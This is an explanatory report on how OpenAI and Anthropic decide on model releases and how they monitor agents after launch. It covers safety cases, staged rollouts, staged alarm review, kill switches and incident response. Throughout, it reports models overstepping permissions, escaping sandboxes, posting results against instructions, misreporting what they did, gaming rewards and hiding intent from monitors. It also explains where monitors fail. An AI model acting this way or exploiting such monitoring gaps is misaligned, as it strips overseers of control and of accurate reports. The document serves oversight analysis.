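Under OpenAI's framework, staff write a report that lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones or a more limited release. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

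Anthropic's policy has a similar structure:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff, who report to the Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, whose colleagues criticise the draft |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees the decision | A committee of the board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company |
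| Can the company go ahead before the overseers approve? | Yes, though the board can reverse the decision | Usually, but not if the case relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose |

The main criticism of OpenAI's arrangement is that leadership can overrule its safety advisers. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster", so leadership can also decide without waiting for its advice. Leadership chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so it could decline to reappoint an adviser who keeps recommending delays. OpenAI's November description requires even less, saying only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

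Somebody has to make the final decision, and a chief executive who can be blamed for it has some reason to listen to concerns. The board's power to reverse that decision is a real check, but a slow one. If the board takes a week to reverse a release, customers will have had the agent for that week. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

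Formally, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than OpenAI's advisers, because the officer makes the decision jointly with the chief executive. Anthropic's policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them, and the officer is also an employee. However, Anthropic shows the full risk assessment to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to hide an objection, while OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary.

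The companies also treat benefits differently. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently" and has no step for weighing benefits against that harm. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. OpenAI's rule is better in principle, since no amount of commercial benefit should excuse a serious chance of mass death. But because the standard is vague, benefits could influence OpenAI's decision without the company admitting it. Anthropic at least has to write down its reasoning, although it could use large benefits to justify a release it considers dangerous.

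### A safety case for a coding agent

Developers increasingly present the written evidence as a safety case. They start with a claim about one use of the system, break it into sub-claims, and give evidence for each. For the online shop's coding agent, the main claim might be that the agent can fix bugs without destroying or leaking customer data more than once a year. The table lists four sub-claims that together would support that claim.

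| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change or delete live data | Its database account is read-only, and testers who tried to write to the database failed | Someone later gives it more access |
| Data can leave the sandbox only in the agent's reports and code | The network is closed, and red-teaming found no way out | Testers missed a connection |
| The agent does not put customer data in its reports or code | Simulated tasks and prompt-injection tests | The failure is too rare for the tests, or the agent recognised them |
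| A filter catches customer data before anyone outside the team sees it | Testers plant records in the agent's output and count how many get through | Real leaks look different from planted ones |

The third sub-claim is the weakest. An engineer can check an account's permissions directly, but has to infer the agent's behaviour from a sample. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which is a large sample by current standards. Suppose the shop's supplier simulated 54,000 jobs and found no leaks. By the 3/n rule, it could be 95% confident that the leak rate was below 1 in 18,000. At 200 jobs a day, there could still be up to about four leaks a year, which is above the case's limit of one.

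The case depends on the filter. If it catches 80% of leaks, the number falls from four a year to 0.8, which is low enough. The supplier now knows that the filter's catch rate matters most, so it can spend its time testing the filter instead of checking the database account again. It also needs to show that the filter doesn't miss the same leaks that the tests missed.

Developers need a starting rate to use a relative result in this calculation. OpenAI reported that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult business tasks. If the older model caused an incident in 1 of every 100 of the shop's jobs, an 89% improvement would reduce that to about 1 in 900, or one incident every four or five days.

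The strength of a case also depends on how its claims combine. If a case needs four independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If three are 99% likely and the fourth is 70% likely, that chance is 68%, and making the first three certain would raise it only to 70%.

Some claims also support one another. Apollo Research is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

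- Training did not reward models for subverting oversight.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, an internal record with no attempts in it would be much weaker evidence. The second claim also depends on the fourth, to the extent that testers rely on reading the model's reasoning.

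OpenAI admits that its safety cases are not as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. In guidelines from September, quoted by The Indian Express, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and attributes the gap to the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability. Aircraft engineers can reuse decades of data on how a part wears out, but a new model may behave in ways its predecessor never did, so developers have to collect much of the evidence again. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A safety case for releasing an agent to customers is harder to make because it has to cover people and systems that the developer has never seen.

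A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong, especially when the people who wrote it want to launch. Its main advantage over a list of test scores is that a critic can identify which claim fails.

### What are the options between release and refusal?

A weak link doesn't have to stop a release altogether. The developer can look for a form of release that avoids it.

| Option | Recent example | What it does well | Main weakness |
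|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Gives time to fix a known fault | Customers wait, and rivals may not |
| A small first group | OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected customers before everyone else | Limits the damage from faults nobody has found | The group may be too small or unusual to reveal them |
| Vetted users only | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Keeps dangerous abilities from most attackers | Excludes many honest users |
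| A restricted version for everyone | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Makes most of the model's abilities widely available | Depends on safeguards that attackers can probe |

Developers often combine limits on who can use a model with limits on what it will do for them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a September launch that began with Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, and then moved to a select group of customers, with ordinary subscribers to follow. By December, OpenAI had split Daybreak into two tiers. Eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service could use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber through one tier and the general-purpose GPT-6 Sol and Luna through the other to look for weaknesses in their own software. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from people its systems have flagged as high-risk.

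Anthropic's June release is the clearest example of a developer giving some users a less restricted version of a model. The public got Fable 5, which has rerouting classifiers, while a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the group got access through Project Glasswing, a programme run with the US government that had just grown from about 50 organisations to about 200.

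Anthropic judged Fable's safeguards ready after testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses the safeguards on almost any request. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out narrower methods that work on a few requests, and one such method may be enough for a determined attacker.

The vetted group has a different weakness because an attacker can break into one of its members. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance each year of losing control of its access. The chance of at least one loss in a year is then 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but enlarging the group does raise the risk, and a developer would need to monitor vetted users after the initial check.

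Keeping the group small also limits the benefits. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. A small online shop would almost certainly not be among the 200, though criminals may attack it with similar tools.

The pairing mainly protects against dangerous users. It does much less to stop an agent from exceeding its permissions on its own, since Fable's classifiers screen for requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. An agent that deletes the wrong table while fixing a tax bug may never touch those subjects. Both versions come from the model that left its weakened sandbox in 39% of Anthropic's test scenarios. A developer whose agent exceeds its permissions has to limit what the agent can reach or delay the release.

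### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would delay GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

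GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at complex tasks but worse at respecting limits. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it could continue with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to external tools or services when this was unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. These faults are worse together because a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the agent doesn't report.

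Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up on a task too early. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose the shop's agent needs the table of tax rates but gets an access error. A lazy agent would report failure, while an overly persistent one would find another account that can open the table. The engineer wants the agent to look for the rates in places it may use and ask for access if it can't find them.

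Training could cause the problem. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing hard tasks, the agent learns to keep going after an error, which is often the right response. A missing software package and a locked database both stop the work, but the agent should install the package and leave the database locked. The more a developer trains an agent not to give up, the better the agent has to be at telling these cases apart.

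This trade-off doesn't always hold. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also much less likely to work around a blocked action. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's December tests, but those tests didn't measure laziness, so they can't show whether OpenAI gave up some persistence to achieve that rate.

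Holding back GPT-6.1 was probably the right decision, and a relatively easy one. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so they missed only the improvement over that model, while the release would have given them less obedient and less honest agents. Weighing benefits against risks can also favour a quick release. GPT-6 Astra caused far fewer unwanted outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, so holding Astra back left customers with the more accident-prone model for longer. But Astra was also far better at hacking, and developers have no common unit for weighing fewer deleted files against more capable cyberattacks.

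In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) praises the decision but worries that it was left to OpenAI. He notes that the company has strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market, and that some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. He mostly rejects the theory that the announcement was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety.

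His argument is good because the only evidence for OpenAI's judgement is a single favourable case. Jain didn't give a figure for the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would hold back another model with the same faults, particularly if a rival had just released a better model.

### How much can a gradual release teach?

Some faults appear only in use, so developers also release gradually to find them. OpenAI argues for this approach by citing its long-running model, whose failures during limited internal use led to new tests and monitoring.

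A calculation shows how much a small release helps. Suppose customers would run a million sessions a day with a new agent, the agent causes harm in 2 of every 100,000 sessions, and the developer takes three days to find and stop the problem.

- Full release: 3,000,000 sessions × 2/100,000 = 60 harms
- Release to 1% of sessions: 30,000 × 2/100,000 = 0.6 harms

The smaller release does a hundredth of the damage. But with an average of 0.6 harms, the chance of seeing even one is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. More often than not, the developer would see no harm during its three-day trial and then release the faulty agent to everyone.

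A longer trial works much better. The next table assumes that the developer cancels the full release if even one harmful session occurs during the trial. If none occurs, the release goes ahead and causes the 60 harms.

| Trial at 1% of sessions | Chance of at least one harmful session | Average total harms |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 |
| 3 days | 45% | 34 |
| 7 days | 75% | 16 |
| 15 days | 95% | 6 |

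How much the developer learns depends on the total number of sessions, so a day and a half at 10% would be as informative as 15 days at 1%. But fewer people get hurt at the smaller share while the developer works out what went wrong. A developer that reacts slowly should therefore start with a smaller share and wait longer.

A 15-day trial at 1% prevents an average of 54 harms but postpones about 15 million sessions, or 275,000 sessions for each harm prevented. Many customers would rather have the agent now if the harm is a misdirected email, but a two-week delay is worthwhile if the harm is the permanent loss of a company's records. Customers can also use the previous agent in the meantime, so they lose only part of the value of the postponed sessions.

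The calculation overstates the benefit of gradual release, partly because it assumes that somebody recognises every harm. If people notice only half of them, the chance that a three-day trial reveals the problem falls from 45% to 26%. People usually notice a deleted database the same day, but a leaked address could go unnoticed for months.

It also relies on the first users resembling the later ones. Security professionals in Daybreak are good at finding hacking problems, but they won't ask the agent to correct a thousand invoices. A small or vetted group includes few attackers, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence about misuse. Like the tests before release, a small trial would probably miss a one-in-ten-million catastrophe, and if it did reveal one, the harm would already have happened.

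thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, gives OpenAI credit for taking its long-running model offline but raises a deeper objection. He thinks learning from use can work if the developer finds the underlying problem. If it only patches each failure as it appears, he argues, the developer is "sitting on a time bomb", because the model will still ignore restrictions whenever they get in the way.

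Suppose the shop's agent posts a report on a public website after an internal upload fails. Training it never to post on that website would prevent a repeat, but the agent might email the report to an outsider next time. The developer could test for this by putting the retrained agent in situations with the same cause but different details, such as a failed payment or a missing password. If it behaves well there too, the training has probably fixed the cause as well as the one incident.

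On balance, gradual release is worth doing for harms that are fairly common, easy to notice and possible to repair, and OpenAI's experience supports this. For severe or hidden harms, the developer needs evidence about the risk before release begins.

### What if a rival is less careful?

If a developer delays a release, a competitor may release something more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both have clauses for this situation, but the clauses have opposite effects.

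OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

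The best argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve little once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's equally capable model refuses nothing, blocking a request mostly inconveniences honest users. But few cases are that extreme. Suppose 100 attackers each try both companies' models, the rival's safeguards stop half of them, and OpenAI's independently stop 98%. About 51 attackers would succeed with at least one model. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 60%, they would still be stronger than the rival's, but about 70 attackers would succeed.

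The condition about overall risk would rule out that change if OpenAI applied it honestly, but the requirement to stay ahead of the rival would not, because it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of the least careful company in the market. If a second company copied the clause, each could cite the other's lower standards as a reason to reduce its own. Rivals' conduct can affect decisions even without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards.

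Anthropic's clauses describe when it will be stricter:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it does |
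| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means past the AI research threshold that Anthropic says it may imminently meet, so the first two commitments could soon matter. They would probably not apply in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would have neither a lead to use up nor uniformly careful competitors to match. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve any decision that relied heavily on the risks posed by rivals.

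The two companies also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unchanged if it can't establish what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic's commitment to delay doesn't apply if Anthropic can't establish this. OpenAI's default is safer, although Anthropic's commitments cover situations in which OpenAI's clause requires nothing extra.

Competition also affects decisions long before anyone invokes a clause. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for preparedness at the company, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Faster tests are an improvement if they find as much as the slower ones did, but some evidence can't be gathered faster, as the three-day trial shows.

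People favour faster release for several reasons. Boehm said of Fable 5 that being first to market matters, and that defenders can only keep up with attackers if everyone can use such models on their own systems. Others argue that the risks are exaggerated, or that restrictions on American research would let China overtake the United States. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that warnings of human extinction were "doomsday narratives".

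The argument about defenders is the strongest of these, but it mainly supports giving defenders access first, as Daybreak and Glasswing do. The argument about China concerns years of industry-wide restrictions, so it has little bearing on whether one company should spend a few more weeks on an agent that misreports its own work.

Developers could escape some of this pressure if they all had to meet the same standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the industry needs to slow down and accept outside evaluation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. OpenAI has also called for international standards on what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be, partly to solve this collective action problem, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Such standards would have to bind the companies that are behind as well as the leaders.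 Jackson says those behind, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have huge incentives to release their latest models despite safety concerns.

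## What do developers watch after launch, and how do they respond?

Customers use an agent in ways its developer never tested, so the developer has to keep learning about it after release. The developer has four main sources of information, and each would reveal different problems with the online shop's coding agent.

| Source | What it could reveal at the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage patterns: which tasks people give the agent, how often and for how long | Engineers have started using a bug-fixing agent to issue refunds | Rare disasters barely show up |
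| Trajectories | The agent edited old invoices because it misread "recent orders" | They are long and full of private data |
| User reports | The agent claimed to have tested a fix but hadn't | People report only what they notice |
| Outcomes in the world | Customers paid the wrong tax for a month | The news arrives late, if it reaches the developer at all |

Anthropic hears about strange behaviour through thumbs-down ratings, emails and posts on social media. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also names employees, regulators and the press as people who may report a problem.

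Trajectories are the most useful source for finding out why something happened. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought they were covered by an instruction not to send Slack messages. Someone who saw only that the alerts were off might have suspected sabotage, which would need a very different fix from a misread instruction.

Real use can also show that a test was too pessimistic. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being scored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This was surprising because people usually worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

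Data from real use is less useful for comparing models, because the users and tasks keep changing. Safeguards also limit what developers can measure. If a monitor stops a run, the developer doesn't find out what the agent would have done next.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

A trajectory from the shop might contain customers' addresses and unreleased code. Having staff read such records at random would be intrusive, and they would learn little because most runs are routine.

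Anthropic introduced a system called Clio in December 2024 to study how people use its models without having staff read their conversations. It works roughly like this:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. Clio removes groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
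5. Staff browse the groups, which run from broad subjects to narrow ones.

This could show an analyst that many people use the coding agent on tax software, without revealing that the shop exists. Clio can also reveal misuse that isn't visible in a single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

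The minimum group size protects privacy but makes Clio a poor tool for finding rare harm. If ten runs in a million are harmful, they will probably either form a group too small to display or be included in a large group of ordinary coding work. A developer that wants to find them has to examine runs individually, even if only with software.

The developer also has to decide how long to keep trajectories. Suppose the shop discovers in June that its agent leaked addresses in March. If the developer deletes trajectories after 30 days, it can no longer investigate. Keeping them for a year would let it find the cause, but anyone who broke into its systems could steal a year of the shop's data.

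Monitoring inside AI companies can also have gaps. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a fairly small minority of its employees had opted out of its monitoring of Claude Code. Some worked with user data that needed privacy protections the monitoring couldn't yet provide.

One compromise is to look more closely at accounts that already seem suspicious. OpenAI gives its monitoring systems more context when they check users it considers high-risk. This affects fewer people than examining everyone's history, though some of those affected will be security researchers with good reasons for their requests.

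### Why most alarms are false

Software can check every run, but harmful runs are so rare that even a very accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms. Suppose customers run an agent a million times, ten of the runs are harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful runs but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens if the developer adds equally accurate, independent checks, each applied only to runs that all earlier checks flagged.

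| Checks | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | About 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | About 1 | 91% |

Only about one in a thousand of the first monitor's alarms is real, even though the monitor sounds excellent. At ten minutes each, reviewing 10,000 alarms would take about 1,700 hours, a week's work for more than 40 people. Reviewers who see so many false alarms will probably also stop reading carefully, as people do with permission prompts.

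A second check reduces the work to about 18 hours and misses only 0.1 harmful runs on average. Developers can use a slow, expensive method for this check because it handles so few runs. If the first check costs a tenth of a cent per run and the second costs 50 cents, using the second on all million runs would cost $500,000. Using it only on flagged runs brings the total cost of both checks to about $6,000.

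This is why developers review runs in stages. A screen that takes little compute checks every run, a stronger model examines the runs it flags, and people review those the model doesn't clear. The first screen should err toward flagging too much, because later stages can clear a false alarm but can't catch a harmful run that the first screen missed.

The figures for two and three checks are correct only if the checks make mistakes independently, which is hard to achieve. Both models may mistake legitimate security work for an attack, for example. If the second check repeats the first one's mistake on 20% of the harmless runs the first one flagged, and is independent on the rest, about 2,080 false alarms remain instead of 100.

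A second check can also dismiss real alarms. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, missed more unauthorised actions with two checks than with one. With both checks, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of unauthorised ones. At those rates, the million runs would produce about 4,000 false alarms and 8.3 real ones. Staging would still help a great deal, but less than in the idealised example.

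### Staged review in practice

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small detectors that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, and the probes run on every token. They need little extra computation because they use numbers the model already computes.

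According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a reviewer model then examines the agent's reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks serious, an investigating agent can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* adds that these agents also analyse system records. The records are useful because an agent's account of what it did may be wrong.

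Anthropic has published more about how many cases each stage handles. In its February system for monitoring staff use of Claude Code, a supervising model flagged around 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flagged cases.

In an early test, the supervising model caught 91% of 187 simulated trajectories containing subtle attacks. It also caught 82 of 83 in two sets that outside testers had supplied. Anthropic hadn't tested the filter that came next, so these results don't give a catch rate for the whole process.

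In real use, neither the supervising model nor employees found anything that would contribute significantly to serious sabotage. This fits the base-rate calculation, which predicts ten thousand flags a week with nothing serious among them if serious sabotage is extremely rare. But a process that missed sabotage would produce the same record, so Anthropic also needs tests with planted attacks.

Google DeepMind has published a similar design for catching misuse. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) compares it with one from Anthropic and finds that they share a basic method, in which probes screen the traffic and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system is meant to catch misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's is meant to catch misuse for cyberattacks, which is harder, probably because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

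Neither of those systems addresses an agent that exceeds its permissions on its own. OpenAI has described its response to that problem in the most detail, and Anthropic has published the most useful figures. Google's misuse system offers little to compare, though Google may well do more than it publishes. Anthropic's figures are from February, months before OpenAI expanded its monitoring, so they may understate what Anthropic does now.

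### Why monitors need the whole trajectory

An action that looks fine on its own can be part of a harmful plan, as in the earlier example of the shop's notes file. OpenAI saw its long-running model get past a security check through a series of steps that could each have looked acceptable.

The whole trajectory also helps a monitor avoid false alarms. Deleting a database table looks dangerous, but it is harmless if the agent created the table ten minutes earlier for a test. The monitor can distinguish harmless deletions from dangerous ones only if it has the earlier steps. It also needs the user's instructions, because the same deletion may be authorised in one run and forbidden in another.

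The difficulty is cost. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and a monitor rereads the whole trajectory after each one. It reads 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on:

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 steps

That is about 500 times as much reading as checking each step once. If the monitor reads the trajectory only after every 50 steps, the total falls to 10,500 steps read, but warnings may come later. A screen that uses little compute also helps, because it can check each step and trigger a full reading as soon as something looks wrong.

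After its experience with the long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the trajectory as the model works and checks for signs that it is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, which they need to do to judge an alarm properly.

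### How fast can OpenAI stop an agent?

OpenAI has published unusually specific figures on how quickly people respond to alarms, but they cover different parts of the response and mostly apply to its own work.

| Figure | What it means | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Target for issuing an alert after the monitoring system picks up concerning activity | Research, and OpenAI's own use of Astra with tools |
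| Another 30 minutes | Time that staff have to show that a top-priority alert is false, after which they should pause the activity | The same |
| 35 seconds | Longest delay between a stop order and the end of the model's output | Research |
| About 20% | Extra computing, as a share of the computing that the system monitors | Research and internal use |

OpenAI announced the two 30-minute targets and the cost estimate in August. The pause rule covers likely violations of a critical security boundary. It puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the activity is safe, as does OpenAI's "cannot rule out" approach to capability thresholds.

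The three times add up to just over an hour. An agent that acts every five seconds could take about 730 actions in that time. A response that takes an hour can interrupt an attack that lasts days. For example, Business Today reported that in OpenAI's replay of the July breach, the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. But an hour is too long when an agent can delete a database with one command, so the developer also needs safeguards that block such actions before they run.

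Developers can also be slow to stop an agent after a quick alert. In a September incident reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI's system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later.

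OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room in November to stop research jobs more dependably. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone orders a stop, the job can't get any more output from the model. If Control Room becomes unavailable, every research job loses access to the model. This is the safer choice, but one fault could interrupt all of OpenAI's research at once.

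CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time to notice a problem or decide what to do. The job's other software may also keep running without the model. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops came from false alarms.

The staff time needed to meet these targets depends largely on the number of false alarms. Handling 110 top-priority alerts a day, at the full 30 minutes each, would take 55 hours of staff time, or about seven people working full days.

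The extra computing that monitoring needs is easier to state, but the available figure is also incomplete. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its model use it monitors, and the total increase depends on that share. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing for the use it covers, and it covers 30% of a company's model use, the company's total computing for running models rises by 6%. A spokesperson said that the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI wouldn't pass it on to customers.

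OpenAI has extended its monitoring since August. By late October, the monitoring covered all internal use of Codex, according to The Tribune. In November, OpenAI said it monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

The response to an alert is different for customers than for researchers. When Astra's monitor detects a possible unauthorised action, it stops the agent. OpenAI may then ask a ChatGPT or Codex user to review the action and decide whether to continue. If the agent runs through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model, the task simply stops. A false alarm in Codex might take one of the shop's engineers a minute to review, but in an overnight API job it could leave the work half done until morning. Customer systems have separate shutdown tools, so the 35-second figure doesn't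 apply to them.

### From an alert to restored access

The case of OpenAI's long-running model is a fairly complete example of what happens after an alarm. The stages below combine the response plan in OpenAI's governance framework with OpenAI's account of the case.

1. Detection. During limited internal use, OpenAI noticed unwanted actions that its earlier tests had not revealed.
2. Triage. The plan requires staff to decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know.
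3. Containment. OpenAI paused access to the model. It also closed a result that the model had posted publicly against instructions.
4. Cause. Investigators look for the root cause and work out how far the damage extends. In this case, the model kept trying where earlier ones would have given up, and OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.
5. Notice. The company decides whom to tell, including any authorities to which it must report.
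6. New tests and fixes. OpenAI turned the failures into tests, trained the model to remember its instructions and built the trajectory monitor.
7. Restored access. OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, then allowed limited use again under monitoring.

Engineers should contain the agent before looking for the cause, because it may still be doing damage. If the shop's agent is editing the wrong invoices, the engineer should first cut off its database access. The engineer should also save the trajectory and the state of the database before repairing anything, since the repair could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

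The account OpenAI published on 20 July gives the least detail about notifying those affected. It doesn't mention whether anyone contacted the people who run the benchmark the model had posted to. Notification would matter much more if a customer's agent leaked private data, such as addresses held by a shop. The developer would have to tell the shop promptly, because only the shop would know whose addresses they were and how to reach those people.

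OpenAI found that improving a model's performance on tests built from real incidents also made it behave more safely in use. These tests were probably the most valuable result, because OpenAI can use them on every later model.

Developers have to be careful about using a monitor's alerts in training, because a model rewarded for avoiding alerts can learn either to behave better or to hide its misbehaviour. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning "can cause a model to hide its intent" (quoted in The Next Web). A developer that trains a model this way could therefore see fewer alerts while the misbehaviour gets worse.

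The evidence made it reasonable for OpenAI to restore limited access, but not to release the model fully. In the replays, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. But it replayed only a small set of situations and didn't report what share of misaligned actions the safeguards caught. A model also doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, partly because OpenAI can't recreate the original environment perfectly. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards.

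Most incidents don't get this much attention. Anthropic is more likely to assign a well-staffed team to a major problem, such as models gaming their rewards, than to a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it depends on judging severity early. As of February, the company hadn't evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught misaligned models.

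### What developers can't see when others run the model

A developer sees the most when people use its own product on its own computers, and less as other companies take over more of the work.

| How the agent runs | What the model developer can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| In the developer's own product | Requests, actions and tool results | What the work leads to afterwards |
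| In another company's product, through the API | Text that goes to and from the model | Who the end user is, and what the product does with the output |
| Through a cloud company | Whatever the agreement with the cloud company allows | Often much of the above |
| On a customer's closed network | What the customer reports | Nearly everything else |
| On a customer's computers, from downloaded weights | What people report or publish | Nearly everything else |

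These limits affect even developers that keep their weights private. Anthropic sells its models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It said in February that it knew less about exactly how other organisations used its models than about its own use. It also makes versions for US national security work, which run on secret and top-secret cloud systems, and it did not monitor how people used those.

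When customers use models through an API, each developer can also end up with only part of an agent's run. If the shop's supplier uses one company's model to plan a repair and another's to write the code, only the supplier has the complete run, so it is in the best position to judge where the actions are heading.

OpenAI treats a model's own alignment, rather than monitoring, as the main way to avoid harm from misaligned behaviour in large-scale external use, according to the Astra system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card values monitoring mostly because it shows OpenAI more of what its models do wrong. The post agrees with these priorities but says OpenAI is playing down how much harder Astra is to monitor than earlier models.

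Developers have the least oversight when customers download a model's weights and run it themselves, because the developer can neither see an incident nor pause the model. If the shop runs its agent this way, it has to record what the agent does and be able to stop it.

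## What did the failures of 2026 show about these methods?

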